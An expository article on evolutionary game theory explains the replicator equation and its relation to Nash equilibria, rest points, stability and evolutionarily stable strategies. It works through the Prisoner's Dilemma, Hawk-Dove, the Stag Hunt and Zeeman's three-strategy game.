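# Nash equilibria and the rest points of replicator dynamics, from infinite well-mixed populations to finite populations with local interaction

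## Games in a population and the replicator equation

Evolutionary game theory studies how behaviour spreads through a large population whose members repeatedly interact in pairs, with each member's outcome depending on what both do. Its best-known model is the replicator equation, a differential equation for the share of the population that uses each strategy. A strategy's share grows if the strategy earns more than the population average and shrinks if it earns less. The older theory of games, which economists built for rational players, centres on the Nash equilibrium, a choice of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. The replicator equation and the Nash equilibrium are defined independently but are closely related.

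The relation between Nash equilibria and rest points matters because Nash's definition doesn't explain how players reach an equilibrium. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Evolutionary game theory*, call this the main criticism of the concept. If successful behaviour spreads through a population, the population could reach an equilibrium even if nobody in it is rational. Nash himself sketched this idea as a "mass action" approach to equilibrium in an unpublished section of his thesis. According to Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, others rediscovered it many years later as the evolutionary approach.

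### Payoffs, strategies and equilibria

In a symmetric two-player game, both players choose from the same n pure strategies. The entry aᵢⱼ of the payoff matrix A is the payoff to a player who uses strategy i against an opponent who uses strategy j. The payoff depends only on the two strategies, so the game has no separate roles such as buyer and seller.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two suspects sit in separate cells. Each can stay silent, which counts as cooperating with the other suspect, or testify, which counts as defecting. The payoffs are years off the sentence, in the version that Miękisz (2018), in *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics*, uses:

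| Payoff to | against Cooperate | against Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

A suspect who defects gets 5 instead of 3 if the opponent cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the opponent defects, so defecting gives the higher payoff in either case. Both suspects would still be better off if both cooperated, since each would get 3 instead of the 1 they get when both defect.

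The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the Hawk-Dove game to describe contests between animals. Two animals want a prize worth v. Doves display but never fight, so two Doves split the prize, and a Dove that meets a Hawk leaves it the whole prize. Two Hawks fight. Each has an even chance of winning the prize or of suffering an injury that costs c, which comes to (v − c)/2 on average. With a prize of 2 and a fight cost of 4, the payoffs are:

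| Payoff to | against Hawk | against Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −1 | 2 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 |

Here the best choice is the opposite of the opponent's.

A mixed strategy is a list x = (x₁, …, xₙ) of probabilities, one for each pure strategy. A player who uses x against an opponent who uses y has an expected payoff of x·Ay, the sum of xᵢaᵢⱼyⱼ over all i and j. Maynard Smith also interpreted x as a population state, in which xᵢ is the share of members who always play i. An animal that meets a random opponent faces the same odds whether half the population always plays Hawk or every member plays Hawk with probability 1/2. The replicator equation, in its usual form, uses the population interpretation, so each individual plays a pure strategy and x describes the mix of strategies in the population.

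A state x is a Nash equilibrium if it is a best reply to itself, that is, if z·Ax ≤ x·Ax for every alternative z. It is strict if equality holds only for z = x. An equivalent condition for a Nash equilibrium, which is easier to check, is that all strategies in use earn the same payoff and no unused strategy would earn more. The payoff of pure strategy i in state x is (Ax)ᵢ, and the population's average payoff x·Ax is the average of these payoffs weighted by the strategies' shares. At a Nash equilibrium none of them can exceed the average, and a weighted average equals its largest term only if every term with positive weight has that value, so the condition holds. Conversely, any state that meets the condition is a Nash equilibrium. A strict equilibrium must be pure, because in a mixed equilibrium each strategy in use is also a best reply.

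The only Nash equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma is universal defection, and it is strict. Hawk-Dove has no symmetric equilibrium in pure strategies, because a Dove among Hawks earns 0 while the Hawks earn −1, and a Hawk among Doves earns 2 while the Doves earn 1. If x is the share of Hawks, a Hawk's expected payoff is −x + 2(1 − x) = 2 − 3x and a Dove's is 1 − x. These are equal at the mixed equilibrium, x = 1/2 (in general, x = v/c). Two players with distinct roles would have other equilibria, in which one plays Hawk and the other Dove, but members of a single population have no roles to determine who gives way.

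### From growth rates to the equation

Maynard Smith and Price proposed a test for whether a population resists invasion by mutants, but the test did not specify how the population's mix of strategies changes over time. Taylor and Jonker (1978) modeled this change in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*. They assumed that each individual uses one pure strategy for life and passes it on to its offspring.

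Let nᵢ be the number of individuals that use strategy i, and suppose this number grows at the per capita rate rᵢ:

dnᵢ/dt = rᵢnᵢ.

The total N then grows at the average rate r̄ = x₁r₁ + … + xₙrₙ, where xᵢ = nᵢ/N. Differentiating the share gives

dxᵢ/dt = (dnᵢ/dt)/N − (nᵢ/N)(dN/dt)/N = xᵢ(rᵢ − r̄).

So far this is bookkeeping, and it holds for any set of growing groups. The game comes in when payoff is read as growth rate. An individual with payoff (Ax)ᵢ leaves (Ax)ᵢ additional individuals per unit of time, so rᵢ = (Ax)ᵢ and

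dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ((Ax)ᵢ − x·Ax).

This is the replicator equation, which Peter Schuster and Karl Sigmund later named. Hofbauer, Schuster and Sigmund pointed out in *A Note on Evolutionary Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics* (1979) that the same equation had already appeared in work on how macromolecules organised themselves before life began.

The replicator equation depends only on differences in payoff. If every entry of A rises by the same constant, (Ax)ᵢ and the average payoff rise by that constant too, and it cancels. In biological terms, the constant could be a background birth rate that all strategies share. It therefore doesn't matter that the −1 a Hawk earns against a Hawk is negative, since adding 1 to all four payoffs would not change how the shares move. Multiplying every payoff by a positive number multiplies every rate of change by that number, so the population follows the same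 path at a different speed.

### Where the assumptions enter

The payoff formula (Ax)ᵢ depends on random pairing. In a well-mixed population any two members are equally likely to meet, so a user of strategy i faces a user of j with probability xⱼ and expects aᵢ₁x₁ + … + aᵢₙxₙ, the i-th entry of Ax. When half the population are Hawks, the formula gives a Hawk an expected payoff of 0.5. If like tended to meet like, so that three in four of a Hawk's opponents were Hawks, its expected payoff would instead be −0.25.

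In an infinite population, actual growth equals expected growth. In a finite population of N individuals, some are lucky in their opponents or offspring, and the shares move in random steps of size 1/N. A result of Thomas Kurtz, which Sandholm (2007) sets out for games in *Evolutionary Game Theory*, justifies ignoring this randomness. For any fixed, finite time span and any margin of error, the probability that the random process stays within that margin of the equation's solution for the whole span tends to 1 as N grows. The intuition comes from the law of large numbers. Even a short interval contains many small steps with nearly the same odds, so their sum is close to its expected value. Because the time span is fixed as N grows, the result does not establish what a population of a given size does over much longer times.

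Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert (2005), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics*, derived a noise term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the population size. In their simulations of a Prisoner's Dilemma that began with 10% defectors, the variance of the defectors' share fell in proportion to 1/N, as did the gap between their mean share and the equation's prediction.

Continuous time enters in a less obvious place. Miękisz derives the equation by supposing that in a short interval ε only a fraction ε of the population plays and reproduces. If a strategy has share x and payoff U, and the average payoff is Ū, its share changes by

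εx(U − Ū)/(1 − ε + εŪ).

Dividing the change in x by ε and letting ε go to 0 gives x(U − Ū). In this limit, the payoffs adjust continuously as the population changes. With separate generations, the whole population is replaced at once based on the old state's payoffs, so it can jump past the point it was moving toward. Taylor and Jonker called this an "overshoot phenomenon" and showed that it can make a stable equilibrium unstable.

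Roca and colleagues list two further assumptions besides infinite size and random meeting. The first is that there is no mutation. The growth of nᵢ depends on nᵢ alone, with no inflow from other strategies, so a missing strategy stays missing. The second is that growth is linear in payoff differences, so doubling a strategy's advantage doubles its growth. This is true by definition if payoffs are offspring, but must be justified separately if they are money or satisfaction.

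### The same equation from imitation

Imitation can lead to the replicator equation. Suppose that nobody is born or dies, but each member occasionally compares payoffs with another member chosen at random. If the other member's strategy has the higher payoff, the first member copies it with a probability proportional to the difference. Sandholm calls this rule pairwise proportional imitation.

A switch from j to i requires that a user of j (share xⱼ) happens to look at a user of i (probability xᵢ). When i has the higher payoff, such switches occur at a rate proportional to xᵢxⱼ((Ax)ᵢ − (Ax)ⱼ), and nobody switches back. When j has the higher payoff, the flow runs the other way and the same expression, now negative, gives the net flow. Adding up over all j, and using the fact that the shares sum to 1, gives

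dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ((Ax)ᵢ − x·Ax)

up to a constant that sets the speed. Parents and genes have dropped out entirely.

Schlag (1994), in *Why Imitate, and if so, How?*, gave a reason to use proportional imitation. He considered players who know little more than the range of possible payoffs, remember only the last round and see how one other player did. He looked for rules that never lower a player's expected payoff from one round to the next, whatever the game and whatever the others are doing. Under such rules, players never switch to a strategy they have not observed. Among those with the largest expected gain, proportional imitation is the only rule under which players never copy someone who did worse.

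The more obvious rule of copying anybody who did better fails the test, because a single payoff is partly luck. Suppose one action always pays 1, while another pays 1.1 nine times in ten and otherwise nothing. The second is worse on average (0.99) but looks better in nine comparisons out of ten. Players who copied every apparent winner would therefore shift towards it. Schlag (1996), in a later paper with the same title, extended the analysis from games to any choice with uncertain payoffs. In both settings, a large population that follows the proportional rule moves approximately as a discrete-time version of the replicator equation, but only in the short run. The argument also assumes that players ignore the effect of their own choices on the population's future, so it justifies the rule for players with quite limited foresight.

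Other imitation rules lead to other equations. Hofbauer and Sigmund note that if members always copy a strategy with a higher expected payoff, however small the difference, a strategy grows when its payoff exceeds the population median, rather than the mean as in the replicator equation.

### The two games in motion

A rest point is a state at which every dxᵢ/dt is zero, so that the population stays where it is. It is stable if a population that starts close enough to it stays as close as one likes. It is asymptotically stable if, in addition, every population that starts near enough converges to it. (Taylor and Jonker used the word "stable" for convergence, so their terms do not match the ones that are now standard.)

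With two strategies, one number x describes the state, and the replicator equation reduces to

dx/dt = x(1 − x) × (payoff of the first strategy − payoff of the second).

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, let x be the share of defectors. A defector expects 5 − 4x and a cooperator 3 − 3x, so

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2 − x).

The right-hand side is positive whenever both strategies are present. Defectors therefore take over from any starting share above zero, which makes universal defection asymptotically stable and universal cooperation unstable. Universal cooperation is still a rest point, because there are no defectors to multiply. The average payoff, 3 − x − x², falls from 3 to 1 as x rises from 0 to 1. Selection favours the strategy that currently earns more, and this can leave the whole population poorer.

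In Hawk-Dove, let x be the share of Hawks. The difference in payoffs is (2 − 3x) − (1 − x) = 1 − 2x, so

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 − 2x).

The share of Hawks rises when it is below one half and falls when it is above. At 10% Hawks, for instance, the expected payoff is 1.7 for a Hawk and 0.9 for a Dove, so the share of Hawks rises at a rate of 0.072 per unit of time. At 90% it falls at the same rate. Close to one half, the distance from equilibrium shrinks at a rate of about half its current size per unit of time, so the mixed equilibrium is asymptotically stable. The all-Dove and all-Hawk states are also rest points, but both are unstable.

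In each game, a population that starts with both strategies present ends at the Nash equilibrium, but each game also has rest points that are not Nash equilibria. Games with three or more strategies can behave quite differently. The general results for the replicator equation are called the folk theorem of evolutionary game theory, and their proofs, like the derivation above, assume an infinite, well-mixed population and continuous time. What does the equation guarantee about Nash equilibria, and which assumption does each guarantee depend on?

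## Why every Nash equilibrium is a rest point, but not every rest point is a Nash equilibrium

The folk theorem of evolutionary game theory has four parts. For the replicator equation of a symmetric game, Hofbauer and Sigmund give them as follows:

- (a) Every Nash equilibrium is a rest point.
- (b) Every strict Nash equilibrium is asymptotically stable.
- (c) If a path starts with all strategies present and converges, its limit is a Nash equilibrium.
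- (d) Every stable rest point is a Nash equilibrium.

All four statements have short proofs, but their converses are all false. The converse of (a) fails because the replicator equation cannot introduce a strategy that nobody uses. This is also why (c) requires all strategies to be present and (d) requires stability.

### Equal payoffs, no growth

At a Nash equilibrium z, all strategies in use earn the same payoff, so that payoff equals the average, z·Az. In the replicator equation, the share of strategy i changes at the rate zᵢ((Az)ᵢ − z·Az). This rate is zero for every strategy in use because (Az)ᵢ = z·Az, and for every unused strategy because zᵢ = 0. Therefore z is a rest point, which proves (a).

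A rest point need not be a Nash equilibrium, because a strategy that nobody uses has zero growth however much it would earn. Universal cooperation is therefore a rest point in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and in any game, so is every population in which everybody uses the same strategy. A game with 100 pure strategies has at least 100 rest points, even if one strategy is best against every opponent and the game thus has only one Nash equilibrium.

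### Rest points are equilibria of smaller games

Every rest point z is still a Nash equilibrium of the smaller game we get by deleting the strategies that nobody uses at z, because all the remaining strategies earn the same payoff. Conversely, by (a), a Nash equilibrium of a smaller game is a rest point there, and it remains one in the full game because the deleted strategies stay absent. In *Technical supplement to “Population Games and Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics”*, Sandholm (2013) calls these states restricted equilibria and proves that they are exactly the rest points of the replicator equation and of a broad class of other imitation processes.

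This lets us count rest points. For each set of strategies that could be present, we look for shares at which they all earn the same payoff. With k strategies there are k unknown shares and k linear equations (k − 1 for equal payoffs, and one because the shares sum to 1), so there is generically one solution, and it counts only if all the shares are positive. Three strategies can be present in seven combinations (each alone, three pairs, and all three together), so a three-strategy game generically has at most seven rest points, and a game with n strategies has at most 2ⁿ − 1.

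"Generically" excludes payoffs that make the equations redundant. For example, if all payoffs are the same, every state is a rest point. Immanuel Bomze's classification of three-strategy games includes such special cases. It has 49 types of dynamics, according to *A general classification of the replication dynamics with a unique fixed point* (2026).

Games with the same rest points can have different numbers of Nash equilibria. Consider two games with three strategies each. In the first, players get 1 for matching their opponent's choice and 0 otherwise. In the second, they get 1 for a mismatch and 0 for a match. Both games have the same seven rest points: three in which everyone plays the same strategy, three in which two strategies have half the population each, and one in which all three have a third. In the matching game, all seven are Nash equilibria. At a half-and-half state, for example,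 both strategies in use earn 1/2 and the absent one would earn 0. In the mismatching game, the absent strategy would earn 1 at that state, and only the state with equal thirds is a Nash equilibrium.

### What happens when a better strategy is introduced

Claims (c) and (d) follow from a single argument. Suppose that z is not a Nash equilibrium. Then some pure strategy i would earn more than the average at z, since if none did, no mixture could either. Payoffs change continuously with the state, so there is a positive number δ and a neighbourhood U of z throughout which i earns at least δ more than the average. Now take a path that is in U and has all strategies present. As long as it stays in U, the share of i grows at a per capita rate of at least δ, so that after a time t

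xᵢ(t) ≥ xᵢ(0) exp(δt).

A share cannot exceed 1. The path must therefore leave U by the time ln(1/xᵢ(0))/δ.

There are states with all strategies present as close to z as one likes, and the paths from all of them leave U, so z is not stable. This proves (d). A path that converged to z would at some point enter U and never leave, which proves (c). (Along a path that starts with all strategies present, a share can shrink towards zero but cannot reach it in finite time, so i is still there to grow.)

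In the Prisoner's Dilemma, when a share x of the population defects, defectors earn (1 − x)(2 − x) more than the average. This advantage is at least 1.71 while x is below 10%. Defectors pass 10% within 7 units of time if one member in a million defects at the start, and within 15 if one in a trillion does. The population can therefore stay near a rest point that is not a Nash equilibrium for a while, but the delay grows only logarithmically as the better strategy's initial share shrinks.

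The argument proves slightly more than (d), because it shows that every path with all strategies present leaves U. So z is a Nash equilibrium if, for each neighbourhood of z, at least one path with all strategies present stays inside. *Higher Order Game Dynamics* (2012) states this stronger version for a family of equations in which payoffs affect, for example, the acceleration of growth instead of its speed.

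Claim (c) helps predict where a population will end up. *Global Convergence for Replicator Dynamics of Repeated Snowdrift Games* (2019) uses it to rule out rest points that are not Nash equilibria as possible end points of a path. But both of the claim's conditions matter. In the mismatching game, a population that starts with only two strategies converges to half of each, although the missing third strategy would earn twice as much. In some versions of rock-paper-scissors, the strategy shares cycle and never converge.

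### The growth rate of an absent strategy

The proof can be restated in terms of one number for each absent strategy. If i is absent at the rest point z, then close to z its share follows

dxᵢ/dt ≈ λᵢxᵢ, where λᵢ = (Az)ᵢ − z·Az.

This λᵢ is the rate at which a few users of i would multiply if they appeared. It is also an eigenvalue of the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives that describes small departures from z. Differentiating xᵢ((Ax)ᵢ − x·Ax) gives terms that all contain the factor xᵢ, except the one that comes from differentiating xᵢ itself. At z, where xᵢ = 0, row i of the Jacobian therefore has λᵢ on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Hofbauer and Sigmund call λᵢ a transversal eigenvalue because the corresponding disturbance leads out of the set of states in which i is absent.

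A rest point is a Nash equilibrium exactly when none of its transversal eigenvalues is positive. Each of these eigenvalues is the payoff an absent strategy would earn minus the population's average payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, universal cooperation has one transversal eigenvalue, 5 − 3 = 2, so it is a rest point but not a Nash equilibrium. Universal defection also has one, 0 − 1 = −1, so it is a Nash equilibrium.

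An eigenvalue of zero is compatible with a Nash equilibrium but leaves stability open. Suppose that two people who meet earn 1 each if both own a telephone, and 0 otherwise. When nobody has one, nobody gains by being the first to get one, so this is a Nash equilibrium, and its transversal eigenvalue is 0. If a share y of the population own telephones, owners earn y and everyone else earns 0, which gives

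dy/dt = y²(1 − y).

This is positive whenever both strategies are present, so telephones spread to everyone from any starting share. They spread very slowly at first. If one person in a million has a telephone, the share takes about a million units of time to reach 10%. The state without telephones is a Nash equilibrium, but no path with both strategies present converges to it, so the converse of (c) is false. The state is also unstable, so the converse of (d) is false too.

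A Nash equilibrium can be unstable even when no eigenvalue is zero. In the Stag Hunt, which Sandholm (2007) uses as an example, a hunter can catch a hare alone but needs a partner's help to catch a stag. Suppose a hare is worth 2, a share in a stag is worth 3, and a lone stag hunter gets nothing. If a fraction x of the population hunts stag, stag hunters earn 3x on average and hare hunters earn 2. These payoffs are equal at x = 2/3, which is a Nash equilibrium. But slightly above 2/3, stag hunters earn more than hare hunters and increase further, while slightly below it they earn less and die out.

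Applied work sometimes equates the Nash equilibria of a game with the asymptotically stable rest points of its replicator equation, as *Studying mixed-species biofilms of Candida albicans and Staphylococcus aureus* does when it models a fungus and a bacterium as players. Every asymptotically stable rest point is a Nash equilibrium, by (d), but the Stag Hunt has a Nash equilibrium that is not asymptotically stable.

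### Strict equilibria attract

At a strict Nash equilibrium, everybody uses a single strategy k, which earns more against itself than any other strategy does. By continuity, k still earns at least some positive amount δ more than each of the others as long as nearly everybody uses it. Let y = 1 − xₖ be the combined share of the other strategies. The advantage of k over the population average is its advantage over the others, weighted by their shares, and so it is at least δy. Hence

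dy/dt = −xₖ((Ax)ₖ − x·Ax) ≤ −δxₖy.

If y starts small enough that xₖ is above 1/2, then y falls at a per capita rate of at least δ/2. Since y never rises and tends to zero, the population stays close to the equilibrium and returns to it, which proves (b).

An asymptotically stable equilibrium need not be strict. In Hawk-Dove, the mixed equilibrium is asymptotically stable, but every strategy earns 1/2 against a population of half Hawks.

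A three-strategy game that Christopher Zeeman studied, and that Szabó and Fáth, in *Evolutionary games on graphs*, use as their example of an attractor that is not strict, has several kinds of rest point side by side. Its payoffs are:

| Payoff to | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 | 0 | 6 | −4 |
| Strategy 2 | −3 | 0 | 5 |
| Strategy 3 | −1 | 3 | 0 |

Six of the seven possible rest points exist. The missing one would mix only strategies 1 and 2, which would need to earn equal payoffs, but strategy 1 earns more than strategy 2 against either one.

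| Rest point | Payoff to strategies in use | Transversal eigenvalues | Nash equilibrium? | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 0 | −3, −1 | strict | asymptotically stable |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 6, 3 | no | unstable |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0 | −4, 5 | no | unstable |
| (4/5, 0, 1/5) | −4/5 | −3/5 | yes | unstable |
| (0, 5/8, 3/8) | 15/8 | 3/8 | no | unstable |
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 2/3 | none | yes, not strict | asymptotically stable |

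Strategy 2 cannot invade the state (4/5, 0, 1/5), but the state is unstable for the same reason as the mixed equilibrium of the Stag Hunt. If strategy 3 becomes slightly more common, it earns more than strategy 1 and continues to spread. The two asymptotically stable states are both Nash equilibria, as (d) requires. Which of them the population reaches depends on where it starts, and the folk theorem does not determine this.

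### A proof that equilibria exist

Since absent strategies cause the trouble, one remedy is to make sure that no strategy is ever absent. Hofbauer and Sigmund use this idea to prove that every symmetric game has a symmetric Nash equilibrium. They add a small inflow ε of users of each of the n strategies and reduce all shares in proportion, so that the total remains 1:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ((Ax)ᵢ − x·Ax − nε) + ε.

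When xᵢ = 0, the right-hand side is ε, which is positive. The population is therefore always pushed away from states in which a strategy is missing. A variant of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem then guarantees at least one rest point z at which all strategies are present. Setting the right-hand side to zero there and dividing by zᵢ gives

(Az)ᵢ − z·Az = nε − ε/zᵢ < nε.

No strategy beats the average by as much as nε. As ε shrinks to zero, the corresponding rest points all stay in a closed and bounded set, so some sequence of them converges. No strategy earns more than the average at the limit, so the limit is a Nash equilibrium.

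In the Prisoner's Dilemma with ε = 0.01, the modified equation has only one rest point, at which just under 1% of the population cooperate. Universal cooperation is no longer a rest point, and the remaining one approaches universal defection as ε goes to zero.

Nash's proofs also deal with absent strategies. Hofbauer (2000), in *From Nash and Brown to Maynard Smith*, reviews three of them. The proof in Nash's thesis takes approximate best replies, finds a fixed point for each degree of approximation and lets the error go to zero, much as Hofbauer and Sigmund do with ε. The best-known proof, from 1951, uses a map that gives extra weight to every pure strategy that would earn more than the average, whether or not anyone uses it. Its fixed points are exactly the Nash equilibria.

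A modified inflow argument shows that the number of Nash equilibria is odd if the Jacobian is non-singular (has no zero eigenvalue) at each of them. Zeeman's game has three, the matching game seven and the mismatching game one. The telephone game has two, which is possible because its Jacobian has a zero eigenvalue at the state without telephones.

### Which changes in payoffs matter

The replicator equation stays the same not only when every payoff rises by one constant, but also when each column of the payoff matrix gets a constant of its own. Suppose that everyone who meets a user of strategy j receives an extra cⱼ, whatever they themselves do. In state x, the payoff of every strategy then rises by the same amount,

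c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ,

and so does the average. The difference (Ax)ᵢ − x·Ax stays the same, and with it the whole equation. The Nash equilibria don't change either, since every possible reply to x gains equally.

So neither the equation nor the set of equilibria depends on how well off the population is. If an outside donor gives 5 to anybody who meets a defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma, two defectors earn 6 each, while two cooperators still earn 3. Universal defection is now better for everyone than universal cooperation, so there is no longer a dilemma, but defectors spread exactly as before. A payment that depends on the recipient's own strategy can change the outcome. If cooperators receive an extra 3 in every encounter, they earn 6 against a cooperator and 3 against a defector, compared with 5 and 1 for defectors, and cooperation takes over.

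Column constants also make it easy to classify games with two strategies. Subtracting each column's diagonal entry from that column leaves only two numbers: a, the first strategy's advantage over the second against an opponent who plays the second, and b, the second's advantage over the first against an opponent who plays the first. If both are positive, the two strategies coexist, with the first at a share of a/(a + b). In Hawk-Dove, a = b = 1, so the share is one half. If both are negative, the same formula gives an unstable equilibrium, and both uniform populations are strict equilibria. In the Stag Hunt, with stag hunting as the first strategy, a = −2 and b = −1, so the unstable equilibrium is at 2/3. If one is positive and the other negative, one strategy earns more against either opponent, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

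All of this assumes that everyone is equally likely to meet a user of strategy j, which is not true on networks where some individuals have more neighbours than others.

### Other ways to imitate

The proofs of (a) to (d) use very little of the replicator equation's exact form. Consider any equation

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢgᵢ(x)

in which the growth rates gᵢ vary continuously with the state and average to zero across the population. Such an equation is payoff-monotonic if one strategy has a higher growth rate than another exactly when it earns more. Many kinds of imitation lead to one. For instance, people might copy a random member of the population, but do so more often when their own payoff is low. Or they might be more likely to copy someone whose payoff is high, without comparing it with their own.

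Hofbauer and Sigmund note that all four claims hold for payoff-monotonic dynamics. At a Nash equilibrium, the strategies in use earn the same payoff, so they grow at the same rate. That rate must be zero because the average growth rate is zero. At a state that is not a Nash equilibrium, the strategy with the highest payoff does better than at least one strategy in use and no worse than the rest. Its growth rate is therefore above the average of zero, and the proof of (c) and (d) still works. Near a strict equilibrium, the strategy that nearly everyone uses has the highest growth rate, which is enough to prove (b).

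The payoffs needn't come from pairwise encounters. Except in the steps that average payoffs over mixed strategies, the arguments require only that payoffs be continuous in the population state. Hofbauer and Sigmund therefore extend the folk theorem to games played in larger groups, where a strategy's payoff may be a nonlinear function of the strategies' population shares.

Payoff invariance is less robust. Suppose payoffs are positive and growth depends on their squares. Adding a constant c to payoffs u and v changes the difference between their squares from (u − v)(u + v) to (u − v)(u + v + 2c). The order of the growth rates stays the same, so the folk theorem still applies and the rest points do not move. But the relative sizes of the differences change, and with three or more strategies the population can follow a different path.

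Every payoff-monotonic equation also shares the main weakness of the replicator equation. Its growth terms contain the factor xᵢ, so every uniform population is a rest point. Sandholm (2007) contrasts this with rules under which people consider strategies directly instead of copying others. In one of them, which gives the Smith dynamic, a person picks a strategy at random from the list of all possible ones and switches to it with a probability proportional to the gain, if there is a gain. The rest points are then exactly the Nash equilibria. (Whether the population reaches one of them is a separate matter.)

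Sandholm proves in the 2013 supplement that if people mostly imitate but compare strategies directly with any positive frequency, all rest points of the combined process are Nash equilibria. At a rest point of pure imitation that is not a Nash equilibrium, direct comparison still moves the population. At any other state that is not a Nash equilibrium, both behaviours shift the population towards strategies that earn more (growth and payoff are positively correlated under each), so their effects cannot cancel out.

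Suppose players in the Prisoner's Dilemma use direct comparison, with a weight of 0.01, alongside imitation. Defectors then appear in a population of cooperators at a rate of 0.01 × 2 = 0.02 per unit of time, even though there were no defectors to copy. For this to happen, cooperators must know what defection would earn before anyone has tried it. The players in Schlag's analysis do not know this, because they see only their own result and that of one other person.

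## Evolutionarily stable strategies, and equilibria the population never reaches

The mixed equilibrium of Hawk-Dove is asymptotically stable, while that of the Stag Hunt is unstable. The test against mutants that Maynard Smith and Price proposed explains this difference, which the folk theorem does not. A strategy that passes the test is called an evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS.

### Resistance to small invasions

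Suppose that everyone plays p, which may be a mixed strategy, until a small share ε of mutants with another strategy q appears. Opponents now play p with probability 1 − ε and q with probability ε, so residents earn more than mutants by

(1 − ε)(p·Ap − q·Ap) + ε(p·Aq − q·Aq).

The strategy p is an ESS if, for every other strategy q, this advantage is positive whenever ε is small enough. The invasion barrier against q is the share of mutants up to which the advantage stays positive.

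When mutants are very rare, what they earn against residents matters far more than what they earn against each other. The definition is therefore equivalent to two conditions:

- Equilibrium condition: q·Ap ≤ p·Ap for every q.
- Stability condition: if q·Ap = p·Ap for some q other than p, then q·Aq < p·Aq.

The equilibrium condition defines a Nash equilibrium. The stability condition applies only to mutants that do as well against residents as residents do against each other, so the rare encounters with other mutants decide the outcome. In a strict equilibrium, every mutant does worse against residents, so the equilibrium is always an ESS.

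In Hawk-Dove, every strategy earns 1/2 against residents who play Hawk half the time. Against mutants who play Hawk with probability h, the residents earn 2(h − 1/2)² more than the mutants, so the mixed equilibrium is an ESS. In the Stag Hunt, against mutants who hunt stag with probability s, residents at the mixed equilibrium earn 3(s − 2/3)² less than the mutants, so that equilibrium is not an ESS. The state without telephones is not an ESS either, because telephone owners gain from meeting each other.

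An ESS need not resist large invasions. Universal stag hunting is an ESS, but hare hunters take over if more than a third of the population switches at once. (In a finite population the definition itself needs changes, because a single mutant has no other mutant to meet.)

### A function that rises along every nearby path

Claim (e) is that every ESS is an asymptotically stable rest point. Taylor and Jonker proved it under a mild regularity condition. Hofbauer, Schuster and Sigmund then found a short proof without the condition, and Zeeman independently found another.

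The proof first restates the definition. Let x = (1 − ε)p + εq be the average strategy after the invasion. Residents earn more than mutants, so p·Ax > q·Ax. The population average x·Ax lies between these two payoffs, so

p·Ax > x·Ax.

This inequality must hold for every x in some neighbourhood of p, which requires that the invasion barriers not shrink to zero as q varies. We need only consider each q that lacks one of the strategies in p, because the line from p through any nearby x leaves the set of possible states at such a q. These q form a closed and bounded set on which the barrier is positive and varies continuously, so the barrier has a positive minimum.

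Now consider the function

P(x) = x₁^p₁ × x₂^p₂ × … × xₙ^pₙ,

in which strategies with pᵢ = 0 contribute a factor of 1. Its only maximum is at x = p, because P(x)/P(p) is a weighted geometric mean of the ratios xᵢ/pᵢ, and this cannot exceed their arithmetic mean, which is at most 1. Along a path of the replicator equation, ln P changes at the rate

p₁((Ax)₁ − x·Ax) + … + pₙ((Ax)ₙ − x·Ax) = p·Ax − x·Ax,

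which is positive everywhere near p except at p itself. A path that starts close to p therefore climbs towards the maximum. It cannot return to lower values of P, so it stays close, and it cannot settle anywhere else, because P would still be rising there. This proves (e). A function that changes in only one direction along paths, as P does here, is called a Lyapunov function. In Hawk-Dove, P is the square root of x(1 − x), which rises from 0.3 at 10% Hawks to 0.5 at the equilibrium.

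If an ESS p uses every strategy, every path that starts with all strategies present converges to it. All strategies earn the same against p, so every other q is an alternative best reply, and the stability condition gives p·Aq > q·Aq however far q is from p. P therefore rises wherever it is positive, except at p itself.

The same reasoning limits how many ESSs a game can have. Suppose that p is an ESS and that q ≠ p uses only strategies that p also uses. Then q·Ap = p·Ap, so p·Aq > q·Aq, and q is not a best reply to itself. Therefore no other Nash equilibrium, and hence no other ESS, uses only strategies that p uses. A theorem that Tim Bishop and Chris Cannings published in 1978 includes the result that a mixed ESS cannot use a pure strategy that is itself an ESS. In the game that rewards players for matching, all three pure strategies are ESSs, so none of the four mixed equilibria is an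 ESS.

### An attractor that fails the test

The converse of (e) is false. Zeeman's game, with payoff rows (0, 6, −4), (−3, 0, 5) and (−1, 3, 0), is a counterexample. The Jacobian at the state (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) has eigenvalues (−1 ± i√2)/3, so the state is asymptotically stable and nearby paths spiral into it. But the state is not an ESS, because it includes strategy 1. Strategy 1 is a strict equilibrium and therefore an ESS, and by the Bishop-Cannings theorem a mixed ESS cannot include a strategy that is itself an ESS.

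A direct check shows where the test fails. Suppose that every resident plays each of the three strategies with probability 1/3, and that some mutants always play strategy 1. Residents and mutants both earn 2/3 against residents. Against a mutant, however, another mutant earns 0 and a resident earns −4/3. If y is the share of mutants, then

dy/dt = (4/3)y²(1 − y),

and the mutants take over.

The outcome is different when each individual plays a pure strategy, because the mix among the other members can then change. Zeeman's *Population Dynamics from Game Theory* describes how extra users of strategy 1 have a slight advantage at first but help strategy 3, against which strategy 1 earns −4. Strategy 3 then gives way to strategy 2, which earns 5 against it, and the disturbance dies out in a spiral.

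So being an ESS is a stronger property than attracting a population of pure strategists. Hofbauer and Sigmund cite a theorem of Ross Cressman that a strategy p is an ESS exactly when the population's average strategy returns to p from nearby for every collection of pure or mixed types that can be combined to give p on average. The average returns to Zeeman's attractor when the types are the three pure strategies, but not when they are the equal mixture and strategy 1.

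Its basin of attraction is also smaller than that of an interior ESS. Some paths that start with all strategies present converge instead to the state where everyone uses strategy 1. The boundary between the two basins is a path that ends at the unstable equilibrium (4/5, 0, 1/5).

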